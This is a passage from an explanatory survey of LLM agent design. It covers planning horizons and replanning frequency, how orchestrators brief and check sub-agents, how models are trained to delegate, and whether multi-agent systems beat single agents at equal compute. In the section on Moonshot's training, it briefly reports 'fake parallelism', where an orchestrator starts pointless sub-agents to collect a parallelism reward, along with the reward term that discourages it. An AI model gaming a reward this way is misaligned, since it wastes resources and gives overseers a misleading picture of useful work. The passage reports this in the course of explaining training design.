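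The best fixed plans raised the trained executor's success by 6.7 points, or about 11 tasks. That is slightly more than one standard error if the two sets of runs are treated as independent, so it could be chance. The 17-point gain with replanning is about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But replanning also lets the planner read each new page and carry facts forward, such as the contributor's name once the executor has found it. The last 3.6 points came from adding written reasoning to both models, so they do not measure the value of planning alone.

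The comparison with no planner is also somewhat uneven, because Erdogan and colleagues trained those executors separately to work without plans and gave them no equivalent of the 15,000 additional plans. WebRL, an earlier method that trains a single model through trial and error, reached 49.1% on the same benchmark without a separate planner. That is higher than the best result with fixed plans and comes within five points of the result with replanning.

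EAGLET, a planner by Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, leaves the executor unchanged. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the task and writes one plan before the executor starts. Its training rewards plans for the difference they make. Two versions of an executor, one skilled and one not, attempt the task with and without the plan. For each executor, a plan that improves the result earns

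(1 + α)ⁿ⁻ᵐ,

where n is the number of steps without the plan, m the number with it, and α = 0.2. A plan that does not improve the result earns nothing. One that improves it and saves two steps earns 1.2², or 1.44. The planner's reward for a plan is the sum over both executors, plus 1 if its output has the required format.

Si and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, the household simulation that Mehta and Datta used, and on simulated science experiments and online shopping. They report average reward, which gives partial credit on the science and shopping tasks:

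| Executor | Without a plan | With EAGLET's plan | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 23% |

The weakest executor gained more than five times as many points as the strongest, GPT-5, which was already close to the maximum of 100. The difference is much smaller when measured by how much of each model's gap to 100 the plan closed. GPT-5 also took fewer steps with the plan, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4 in the household and science tasks. A stronger model can therefore still benefit from a plan, at least when the planner was trained for the same kind of task.

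Roughly half of GPT-4.1's gain from using EAGLET's plans on ALFWorld required the trained planner. GPT-4.1 scored 75.5 without a plan, 79.5 with a plan it wrote itself and 84.0 with EAGLET's. Before the reward-based training, when the planner had learned only from example plans, its plans did no better (79.6) than GPT-4.1's own.

EAGLET's planner trained on tasks from the same three environments, so its plans probably contain knowledge of these simulations as well as a sensible order of steps. The executor can instead learn this knowledge through its own training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.8 without a separate planner after training with a method called GiGPO, while the untrained version scored 59.4 with EAGLET's plans. Training the executor took about 400 rounds of reinforcement learning, compared with about 50 for the planner. Adding EAGLET's plans to the trained executor raised its score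 to 87.6.

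## How far ahead should an agent plan, and how often should it replan?

In Erdogan and colleagues' website experiment, agents did best when the planner wrote a new plan after every action. But each new plan requires another model call and can be worse than the plan it replaces. An agent could instead plan further ahead and replan less often. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes this as a choice between coherence and grounding. The steps of a full plan fit together, while an agent that plans one step at a time can base each step on what it has just observed.

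### Three schedules

An agent with a full-horizon plan, like ReWOO, writes every tool call before the first one runs. An agent with a single-step horizon, as in a ReAct loop, chooses one call and reads the result before choosing the next. With replanning on demand, the model writes a full plan and the harness runs it, calling the model again only if something goes wrong, to rewrite the remaining steps.

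Suppose an agent is asked whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. A full plan would have four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent company, and compare the two employee counts. If the instructions and tool descriptions take up 10,000 tokens and each call adds 200, an agent that plans one step at a time reads about 41,200 tokens, because it rereads the instructions before every call. An agent that writes the full plan first reads 10,000 tokens, but each replan adds slightly more than 10,000, so after three replans it has read about as much as the single-step agent. On longer tasks, each replan also includes a longer record of earlier steps. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how replanning becomes slower as this record grows.

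Suppose the plan asks for "employees" but the database uses the name "employee_counts". A full plan without replanning fails. A single-step agent and an agent that replans on demand both see the error and can try another name. These two differ more when a call returns a plausible but wrong result, such as a different company called Instagram. Because no call has failed, the agent that replans on demand runs the rest of its plan, as ReWOO would, while the single-step agent reads the result and might notice the mistake.

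### Full plans for questions about data

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that plan one action at a time with agents that plan the whole task and replan when needed. Many earlier comparisons did not let the full-plan agent replan, so they could not separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of being unable to recover. In this study, the prompts differed only in whether the agent had to write the entire plan or one action at a time. Both agents had the same tools and the same ten worked examples, and could make up to 30 tool calls and eight retries.

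Four models attempted 2,044 questions about two large databases, Wikidata and Freebase, and 1,000 sets of one to five HotpotQA questions, which require searching Wikipedia. Each model attempted everything three times. These are some of the results:

| Questions and model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, single step | Input tokens, single step ÷ full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro (Wikidata), GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% | 4.6 |
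| GrailQA (Freebase), GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 2.3 |
| GrailQA (Freebase), Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA sets, GPT-5-mini | 60.5% | 59.3% | 1.8 |
| HotpotQA sets, Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 1.4 |

Full plans and step-by-step planning were within four percentage points in accuracy in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Full plans typically needed a third to a half as many input tokens as step-by-step planning. Otani and colleagues conclude that planning step by step has no clear advantage in accuracy. The database results support this well, but on HotpotQA their own analysis found a statistically significant advantage for step-by-step planning with two of the four models.

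The savings in money are probably smaller than the savings in input tokens. Three of the four models wrote more output with full plans, and output usually costs more per token. If output costs five times as much as input, full plans cut Qwen3-235B's cost on HotpotQA by only about 13%. Providers also often charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier call, which makes resending the instructions cheaper.

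Single-step agents generally did not cope better with complicated questions. A question's depth is the length of the longest chain of calls that depend on each other, and its breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth. The question about Google and Instagram has a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3. Greater depth and breadth generally lowered accuracy for both designs. The size of this effect did not differ significantly between them in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in six of the other seven, the single-step agents lost more accuracy.

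To simulate faulty tools, the researchers then switched off the automatic matching of similar database names and reduced each Wikipedia search from ten documents to one. Averaged over all models and question sets, accuracy fell by 3.5 points with full plans and 4.9 points with single steps. Almost all of this difference came from Gemini-3-Flash, and without it the average drops were 3.5 and 3.3 points.

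As a single-step agent, Gemini-3-Flash often repeated a failed call word for word. It made at least one repeated call on 45.5% of the HotpotQA sets, compared with 5.9% when it wrote full plans. In one case, it had to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. After three failed searches, it sent the last one again unchanged. With a full plan, some of its searches also failed, but it looked up the other director in the question and then reworded its search about Schlesinger. Having to rewrite the rest of the plan may have made it reconsider. GPT-5-mini, the other reasoning model, repeated calls on 39.5% of these sets as a single-step agent, but the two models without built-in reasoning rarely did so in either design. The repetition therefore looks more like a weakness of particular models than a general problem with single-step agents.

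### Why structured data suits a full plan

Querying a database doesn't change it, so a failed lookup does no damage. The tool descriptions and worked examples show in advance which operations exist, and a plan can use placeholders for results that later calls need. Failures are also easy to detect because a bad query usually returns nothing.

On an unfamiliar website, an agent first has to find out which pages and buttons exist. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) had agents write a new plan after exploring a site. The agents completed more of their subgoals, even though the new plans resembled human plans less closely. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that perfectly matched the human plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1%.

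Planning ahead may matter more when a single mistake ends the task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning problems in which one impossible action ended the attempt. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable problems when it wrote a complete plan, but no setup solved more than 40% when acting step by step. The problems were no harder step by step, because an agent with enough steps could write the complete plan first and then carry it out, but the agents mostly acted without checking the current state. Ending the attempt after one impossible action also removed the main advantage of working step by step, which is being able to recover from an error.

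### Rewriting the plan during a game

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) tested plans in games where the situation changes or is partly hidden. In Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to unlock 22 achievements. In POGS, the player searches a network for a target but sees only nearby connections.

In these experiments, the model reads a new observation and chooses an action at every step, whether or not it writes a plan. What varies is how often it writes a new plan, which replaces the old one in its context. Llama-3.3-70B played 100 games of Crafter at each frequency:

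| New plan | Score (maximum 1) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps gave the best result, but it was only slightly better than never planning and used about 20 times as many output tokens. If the score is the share of achievements unlocked, the gain is less than one achievement.

In POGS, the agent that planned at every step most often went back to the node it had just left, and it succeeded less often than agents that planned occasionally. Agents that never planned also went back and forth a lot. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a plan keeps an agent consistent, but that constant rewriting makes it change its mind. They describe this as an instability cost,

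C = k · f · (1 − Q),

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q is 1, replanning costs tokens and time but causes no instability. The formula expresses their hypothesis, and they did not measure its terms.

The best frequency also depends on the model, so the result for Llama-3.3-70B does not establish that every agent should replan every few steps. In Crafter and a set of text adventures, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did worse the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in POGS when it planned once at the start or not at all, perhaps because the game was easy for it.

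Could the agent decide for itself when to plan? Prompts such as "plan only when necessary" did not work reliably, because models tended to plan either always or never. The researchers therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games by the 70B model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then learned from its own games by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained versions that never planned on the same games with the plans taken out:

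| Training | Score, never plans | Score, chooses when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Learning to plan made the agent worse when it had no examples to imitate. When trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning, the planning agent slightly outscored the 70B model's best result while writing 85% fewer tokens. During reinforcement learning, it began to plan less often and more briefly. Part of its advantage over the version without plans may come from the explanations in the larger model's plans rather than from choosing the right moments to plan. Penalizing long plans during training also reduced planning with little effect on the score, so a well-trained agent may need few written plans.

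The harness can decide when an untrained agent should replan. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) studied agents that work with a partner and replan only when the partner's behaviour contradicts their beliefs about it. In one setting, such an agent replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490, while one that relied on another model to judge when to replan did so 119 times and earned 1,480. Unlike replanning only after errors, replanning when the partner acts unexpectedly can respond to a change even when no action has failed.

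### Why the best-looking next step can be wrong

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a step-by-step agent follows a greedy policy. In situation s, it chooses the action a with the highest immediate score u(s, a) and ignores the action's later consequences.

Take the question "In which country was the director of *Blade Runner* born?" An agent starts at the film's entry in a database and can follow one of two links. The scores here are invented:

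| First link | Immediate score | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Country of production | 0.8 | United States, a wrong answer |
| Director | 0.6 | Ridley Scott, whose entry includes a birthplace |

The production link looks better because the question asks for a country, so a greedy agent follows it and fails. Beam search, which here keeps the two best-looking paths, would also fail if two wrong links scored higher than "director". An agent that looked one step further along each link would find that only "director" leads to a birthplace.

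Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large reward by greedily choosing the action it scores highest. Whatever scores it gives two actions, there is an environment where the preferred action earns nothing and the other leads to a reward of any size. But this is a worst case. The greedy choice would be correct if the scores already reflected later consequences, and a model that reasons before acting may take those consequences into account. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether LLM agents are short-sighted in this way.

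The researchers tested it with questions about Freebase, giving agents a section of the database that was certain to contain a path to the answer. They marked a first link as a trap if it had a high immediate score but led away from the answer while a better link was available. Their proposed method, FLARE, chooses each action as follows:

1. A model proposes up to eight possible actions.
2. The program simulates 16 sequences of up to three actions each.
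3. A model compares the sequences and scores each one as a whole.
4. Each action's value becomes the average score of the sequences that contain it.
5. The agent carries out only the best first action, then repeats the process from its new position.

To decide which action to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of

Q + 1.4 · √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where Q is the action's average score so far, n is how often the program has tried it and N is the number of simulations from this position. After seven simulations, an action with an average of 0.6 from six tries gets 1.34, while one with 0.5 from a single try gets 1.88. The program explores the less familiar action next.

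The table also includes a simpler lookahead of two steps. Accuracy is the average over three question sets, four older models such as GPT-4o and two agent designs:

| Method | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 83.2% |

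Traps had high immediate scores by definition, and the single-step agent chose links by that score, so the 55.6% doesn't show how often agents generally make a bad first choice. Beam search chose more traps than the single-step agent but answered more questions correctly. An intervention provides better evidence that the first choice matters. The methods performed similarly when the researchers forced them all to start with a correct link, and they all failed when forced to start with a trap.

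Lookahead can also fail, because the reward may lie just beyond the simulated steps. Wang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps can miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards. For example, an agent that looks three steps ahead in a 41-step task could miss ten.

FLARE also raised success on 200 ALFWorld household tasks to 77.8%, from 61.3% with ReAct. An agent trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% without simulating ahead during the task, so such simulation is not the only way to avoid short-sighted choices.

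### Where the studies conflict

The three studies changed different parts of the agent:

| Study | What varied | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Otani and colleagues | How often the model reads results and chooses actions | Full plans with replanning on demand, for similar accuracy at lower cost |
| Paglieri and colleagues | How often the model rewrites its plan | Occasional planning, for the 70B model |
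| Wang and colleagues | Whether the agent simulates outcomes before acting | Simulating ahead before every action |

The studies disagree most about replanning at every step, which hurt the agents in Paglieri and colleagues' games but is part of FLARE. The instability formula suggests that frequent replanning may help only when the new plans are good. FLARE's simulations follow the database's actual links, so each new plan is based on evidence about where the actions lead. The game-playing agent rewrote its plan without such a check. Erdogan and colleagues' planner also replanned successfully at every step, after training to do so. None of these studies varied both plan quality and replanning frequency to test this explanation.

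FLARE's results are weak evidence for replanning so often. In ALFWorld, a similar search that carried out its whole plan without replanning succeeded on 73.5% of tasks, 4.3 points below FLARE. That gap is about one standard error, so most of FLARE's advantage over ReAct may come from the search rather than the replanning.

Otani et al. and Wang et al. both tested agents on GrailQA and WebQSP, two sets of Freebase questions, but only Wang et al. found that single-step agents did consistently worse. The agents in Otani et al. could copy from similar solved questions and start a new lookup after a mistake. Those in Wang et al. had to move from entry to entry, and the single-step agents seldom found the answer after a wrong turn. Writing a full plan also did not involve simulation, so a model could make the same short-sighted choice while writing one.

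Simulation is harder outside a database or a game. A model can still imagine what would happen. Tree of Thoughts, for example, is a prompting method that has the model explore several imagined continuations. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that it used about ten times as many tokens as a direct request without a clear gain.

Coding agents may also struggle to get the savings from full plans. An agent usually can't write out every edit before it has read the code. If it plans with a list of subtasks instead, as with `update_plan`, it still needs a model call at each step.

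## How does an orchestrator hand work to sub-agents?

The harness treats delegation like any other tool call. The orchestrator sends a brief, and the sub-agent's report comes back as the result.

### One delegation from start to finish

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, describe this exchange formally for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. If H is the orchestrator's trajectory so far and b is the brief, the harness starts a separate trajectory

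H_sub = (b, s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, r),

where s₁ to sₙ are the sub-agent's steps and r is its report. The sub-agent never sees H, and the orchestrator never sees the steps. Both agents can be the same model, as they are in SearchSwarm, where the orchestrator has a 128,000-token window and each sub-agent has 64,000.

In one of their runs, the question asked for an unfinished Australian motorway that matched several clues. Its first northern section had opened in late 2025, it once had another name, and its lead construction consortium had built the first segment of a national rail upgrade. The run went as follows:

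1. **Decision.** The orchestrator listed the clues and decided to investigate several of them at once.
2. **Briefs.** It wrote three, on the motorway, the railway and the former name.
3. **Fresh contexts.** Each sub-agent started with only its standing instructions and its brief.
4. **Separate loops.** The sub-agents searched and read pages in parallel.
5. **Reports.** All three named the Coomera Connector in Queensland.
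6. **Check.** The orchestrator compared this answer with the clues and noticed that two different consortia had built the motorway and the railway, with one company, Fulton Hogan, in both. It sent out two more sub-agents, one of them to find out whether Fulton Hogan had led both consortia.
7. **Integration.** The report confirmed that it had, and the orchestrator wrote the answer with its sources.

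The check caught a real gap but missed an inconsistency. The final explanation says the name "Coomera Connector" was publicly announced in August 2025, but it also quotes a 2021 parliamentary answer that uses the name.

When an orchestrator delegates depends on its instructions as well as the task. Lan and colleagues tell the orchestrator to hand over anything that needs several steps of investigation. OpenAI advises developers to delegate independent tasks, such as reviewing separate documents, and to keep short tasks and steps that depend on each other with the main agent.

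### What goes into a brief

Lan and colleagues' orchestrator must write each brief as if to a new collaborator. The brief must state the subtask, the expected result, why the subtask matters, what the orchestrator has already established, what is still uncertain and which leads it has ruled out. They report that sub-agents given only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or reinvestigate settled facts.

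Suppose the agent rebuilding delta wants to delegate syntax highlighting. A poor brief might be:

> Add syntax highlighting to our version of delta. Report back when it works.

A better one might be:

> We are rebuilding delta, a command-line program that displays the differences between versions of a file. You can run the original in /original but not read its code. Your part is syntax highlighting. Our output must match the original's exactly, including colour codes. The original reads its colours from a configuration file, and command-line options override them. The function get_colours() in options.py already handles this, so use it instead of reading the configuration file yourself. We don't yet know what the original does with unfamiliar file types. Edit only highlight.py, because another agent is working on compare.py. Compare your output with the original's on every file in /samples.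 Report which samples match, which don't, and the commands that reproduce each difference.

With the first brief, the sub-agent may never find the configuration file, or may write a second piece of code to read it. It may also change a file that another agent is editing. If it reports only that highlighting works, the orchestrator can't tell what it tested.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kimi Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot, rebuilt seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent first wrote the code shared by all the program's commands. It then wrote a brief for each sub-agent that assigned specific commands and source files, described the shared interface, and requested a comparison with the original program.

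Some evidence suggests that instructions like these help. Lan and colleagues tested the model DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. It answered 47.7% correctly without sub-agents, 50.0% with a delegation tool but no guidance on using it, and 57.7% with the full instructions. The first gain could easily be due to chance, while the total gain of ten points is about two standard errors. But the full instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more often, compare possible answers and demand sources, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the better briefs contributed.

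A Codex sub-agent can receive the main agent's whole history, only its last few turns, or none of it, according to Vaughan's (2026) developer guide, *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2*. Copying the whole history makes omissions from the brief less of a problem, but it also fills the sub-agent's context with the clutter that delegation is supposed to keep out. Vaughan recommends a full copy only if the sub-agent is continuing exactly the same task.

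### Checking the report

The orchestrator can't see the sub-agent's steps, so it needs to be able to check the claims in the sub-agent's report. In SearchSwarm, every important conclusion must have a link to its source. The trained orchestrator seems to use these links. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools such as web search, 26.4% of its tool calls opened a specific page and only 11.1% were new searches. Lan and colleagues found that it often opened pages cited in the reports.

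In coding tasks, the sub-agent also leaves files behind, so the orchestrator can run the code itself. Claude Code can require a report to have a fixed format, such as a list of file names. The harness rejects reports in the wrong format and treats the call as failed after five such attempts. A program can therefore read any accepted report, but the file names in it may still be wrong.

### Fixed roles and sub-agents created on demand

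Early multi-agent systems fixed the division of labour in advance. MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, organized agents like a software company. In MetaGPT, agents in roles such as product manager and architect followed a predefined process. A fixed process is predictable, but its developers have to foresee how every task should be divided.

In newer systems, the orchestrator decides during the task which sub-agents it needs. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls a system an agent swarm if one orchestrator creates sub-agents with different roles, tools or models and runs them in parallel. Other designs fix some of these choices in advance. In April 2026, Kimi Code's documentation, *Agents and Subagents*, listed three ready-made types of sub-agent for coding, exploring and planning. The main agent chose the type and wrote the brief, but the type determined the tools. A planning sub-agent could not edit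 files or run commands, which limited the damage it could do.

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, go further by having the orchestrator specify each sub-agent completely. They describe any agent as a combination of four things,

Φ = (I, C, T, M),

where I is the instruction, C the context, T the tools and M the model. For delta's syntax highlighting, I would be the goal of matching the original's colours and C the facts about the configuration file. T might be a command line and a file editor, and M a strong model. For the error messages, the orchestrator could choose a cheaper model. The brief corresponds to I and C together, while T and M determine what the sub-agent is able to do.

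AOrchestra's orchestrator has only two possible actions, Delegate(Φ) and Finish(answer). It never runs a command itself, so even a check of someone else's work needs a new sub-agent. Each sub-agent returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and error messages if it failed. Ruan and colleagues define the orchestrator's aim as maximizing the expected value of

success − λ · cost,

where success is 1 or 0 and λ sets the price of spending more. If an additional sub-agent costs $0.20 and raises the chance of success by five percentage points, it is worthwhile as long as λ is below 0.25 per dollar.

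With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra succeeded on 80.0% of GAIA tasks, compared with 49.1% for a single agent in a ReAct loop. Its success rate was also higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (52.9% versus 28.6%) and SWE-bench Verified (82.0% versus 64.0%). But the result depends heavily on which single-agent harness is used. With DeepSeek V3.2, a simple harness called mini-SWE solved 84% of the SWE-bench tasks, while AOrchestra solved 76%. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of delegation, because the harnesses also differ in other ways.

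### How Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code delegate

Li and colleagues examined how three current products delegate on the same 354 coding tasks, using GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code:

| | Codex | Claude Code Dynamic Workflows | Kimi Code AgentSwarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sub-agents start | Individually, each with its own brief | From a script that the main agent writes | As a batch, from a shared template |
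| Main agent in the meantime | Keeps working and exchanges messages | Stays free while the script runs | Waits for the whole batch |
| Files | Shared | Shared, or a separate copy for each sub-agent | Shared |
| Median start of the first sub-agent | 4.0% of the way through the run | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| Median share of the run with at least two sub-agents active | 23.9% | 52.7% | 15.6% |

Codex can delegate early, before it has planned the rest of the task, because starting a sub-agent takes a single call and the main agent continues immediately. Results arrive one by one, so the main agent can use the first while other sub-agents are still working. In 24.3% of its runs, however, Codex started sub-agents but never ran them in parallel. Its sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, whereas SearchSwarm allows only one level of delegation.

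As of May 2026, Codex was supposed to delegate only when the user asked, according to OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI says elsewhere that developers who use its models through the API can now add instructions about when the main agent should delegate.

Claude Code's main agent writes a script that starts the sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example for finding security gaps in a website's code. One sub-agent lists the relevant files, and the script then starts another for each file with the brief "Audit [file] for missing authentication checks." A brief this short can be enough when the file contains everything the sub-agent needs. The script can run up to 16 sub-agents at once by default and 1,000 in total. It keeps their reports in variables, so only the final result enters the main agent's context.

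Such a script is an explicit plan that a program carries out. Unlike a to-do list, it guarantees that every step at least starts. But the script also determines what happens next, so if a report reveals something the script has no branch for, the main agent can't respond until the run ends or someone stops it. The main agent can adapt between scripts, for example by writing one to understand the code, one to change it and one to test the result.

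Kimi Code's instructions tell the main agent to explore and divide the task before launching a batch, which explains its late start. The seqtk run, which had a 40-minute limit, shows the drawback of waiting for the whole batch. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent started 20 sub-agents within 11 seconds. Two of them finished, but the main agent was still waiting for the other 18 when time ran out. It never combined or tested the parts, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Codex's main agent could have started checking when the first report arrived.

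### How models learn to delegate

Some models don't delegate even when they have the tool and instructions to use it. Lan and colleagues' starting model, Tongyi DeepResearch, never called a sub-agent in their harness. On Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* page, Moonshot describes a related problem called serial collapse, where the orchestrator hands everything to one sub-agent. Developers have tried both imitation and reinforcement learning to teach models to delegate.

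**SearchSwarm uses imitation.** Lan and colleagues had other models answer questions in their harness and recorded the runs. They kept only runs that ended in a correct answer and had no faults such as invented sources or repeated identical calls. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to reproduce the text that the orchestrator and sub-agents had each written in those runs, but not the search results or reports they had received. In some runs, the researchers paired a strong orchestrator with weaker sub-agents, because unreliable reports forced it to divide the work carefully and verify the results. The training has no explicit reward, but because only successful runs are kept, the model learns whatever the orchestrator did in them, some of which may have been unnecessary.

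In *MAS-Orchestra*, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) trained a small orchestrator model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to specify in one step which sub-agents to start, what each should do and how their results fit together. A program then carries out this plan, and the orchestrator sees no intermediate results. The training reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

The training method, GRPO, generates several arrangements for the same question and compares their rewards. If two of eight lead to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. This avoids judging each delegation separately, but an arrangement can earn the reward by luck. Ke and colleagues found that reasoning models were worse orchestrators than an ordinary instruction-following model. They tended to solve the problem first, then give it to a single sub-agent,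 even if the sub-agent was the stronger model.

**Moonshot also rewards parallel work at first.** Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, introduced an agent swarm in which reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the orchestrator's reward as

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish.

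The first term rewards the quality of the final result. The second rewards a real gain in speed over working in sequence, which counters serial collapse. The third rewards sub-agents finishing their work, which discourages fake parallelism, where the orchestrator starts pointless sub-agents to collect the reward for parallel work. Both λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result is rewarded.

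According to the Prompt Engineering Guide, an educational website, Moonshot measures the length of a run in critical steps, which depend on the slowest sub-agent in each parallel stage. Three sub-agents that take 20 steps each add 20 critical steps. If the same total work is split into 50, 5 and 5 steps, they add 50. This measure therefore favours dividing the task evenly. Schmid writes in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that the training tasks benefit from parallel work but that their prompts don't contain instructions to use it.

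### Results against a single agent

Each of the three systems scored higher with sub-agents than its single-agent baseline:

| System | Benchmark | Single-agent baseline | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchSwarm | BrowseComp | 43.4 (before training) | 68.1 |
| SearchSwarm | BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 53.3 (after training) | 73.3 |
| MAS-Orchestra | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 62.1 | 66.3 |
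| MAS-Orchestra | HotpotQA | 46.4 | 49.0 |
| MAS-Orchestra | BrowseComp+ | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | WideSearch (gathering many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |

SearchSwarm's gain of 24.7 points on BrowseComp came from both training and delegation. On a subset of 200 questions, the trained model scored 52.0 with its sub-agents switched off, while the starting model scored 43.5. So roughly a third of the gain came from the model getting better at working alone, even though its training included no single-agent runs.

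On BrowseComp-ZH, allowing the trained model to delegate raised its score by 20 points. But the single agent had only one 128,000-token context, without compaction, while each sub-agent added a new one, so the extra context could explain much of the gain. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context differently, scored 67.9 on BrowseComp, almost the same as SearchSwarm.

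On AIME, a mathematics benchmark, MAS-Orchestra improved the score by choosing a suitable method for each problem, such as having the model criticize and revise its answer. The gain was just over one problem out of 30. Ke and colleagues allowed at most one sub-agent on this benchmark, and the orchestrator learned to give it the whole problem rather than divide the work. On BrowseComp+, the orchestrator did divide the work, typically into three or four parallel searches. But it had trained on 80% of that benchmark's questions, while the single agents had no such training.

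Moonshot's gains are larger, but according to the survey, the company has not published enough about its data and training for others to reproduce them. The swarm also finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The extra speed doesn't make it cheaper to run, since ten sub-agents working for one minute can use as many tokens as one agent working for ten minutes.

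## Do sub-agents beat a single agent given the same compute?

SearchSwarm, MAS-Orchestra and Kimi K2.5 all scored higher with sub-agents than a single agent did. But runs with sub-agents usually use more tokens, and a single agent might have done as well with those extra tokens. To test whether the design itself helps, researchers have to give both sides the same compute, which they usually measure in tokens or money. In experiments that came close to this, sub-agents seldom beat a single agent on reasoning questions. These experiments involved little tool use, however, so they mostly leave out cases where sub-agents gather information for the orchestrator.

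### Anthropic's research system

The best-known result in favour of sub-agents comes from Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which described the Claude chatbot's Research feature in June 2025. An orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 plans the search and starts several sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4. The orchestrator saves its plan outside the context because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.

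On an internal test, this system outperformed a single agent with Opus 4 by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator divided the work among sub-agents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The system also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used nearly four times as many as single agents, though the two groups may have handled different tasks. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Anthropic later said multi-agent systems used three to ten times as many tokens as single agents for equivalent tasks.

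Anthropic itself attributes the gain mainly to using more tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp scores, token use alone explained 80% of the variance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

This correlation can't show what a single agent would have done with the extra tokens. Suppose the single agent scored 40 points with one million tokens and the team scored 76, about 90% more, with four million. If a single agent given four million tokens would have scored 70, the sub-agents added only six points. If it would have scored 45, because it stopped early or lost track of the task, they added 31. Anthropic's figures fit either case. The comparison also mixes two models, since only the orchestrator ran Opus 4.

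panicdev (2026), in *Claude 블로그 되짚어보기 #77*, quotes a warning from Anthropic's later guidance that points towards the first case. Some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then found that a single agent with better prompts did just as well.

### What newer models gain

Anthropic has since published single-agent and multi-agent scores for the same model on BrowseComp. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's own system card, a document that accompanies a model's release, and R&D World (2026), a trade publication, lists those for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The last column is a calculation from these scores:

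| Model | Single agent | Multi-agent | Share of wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

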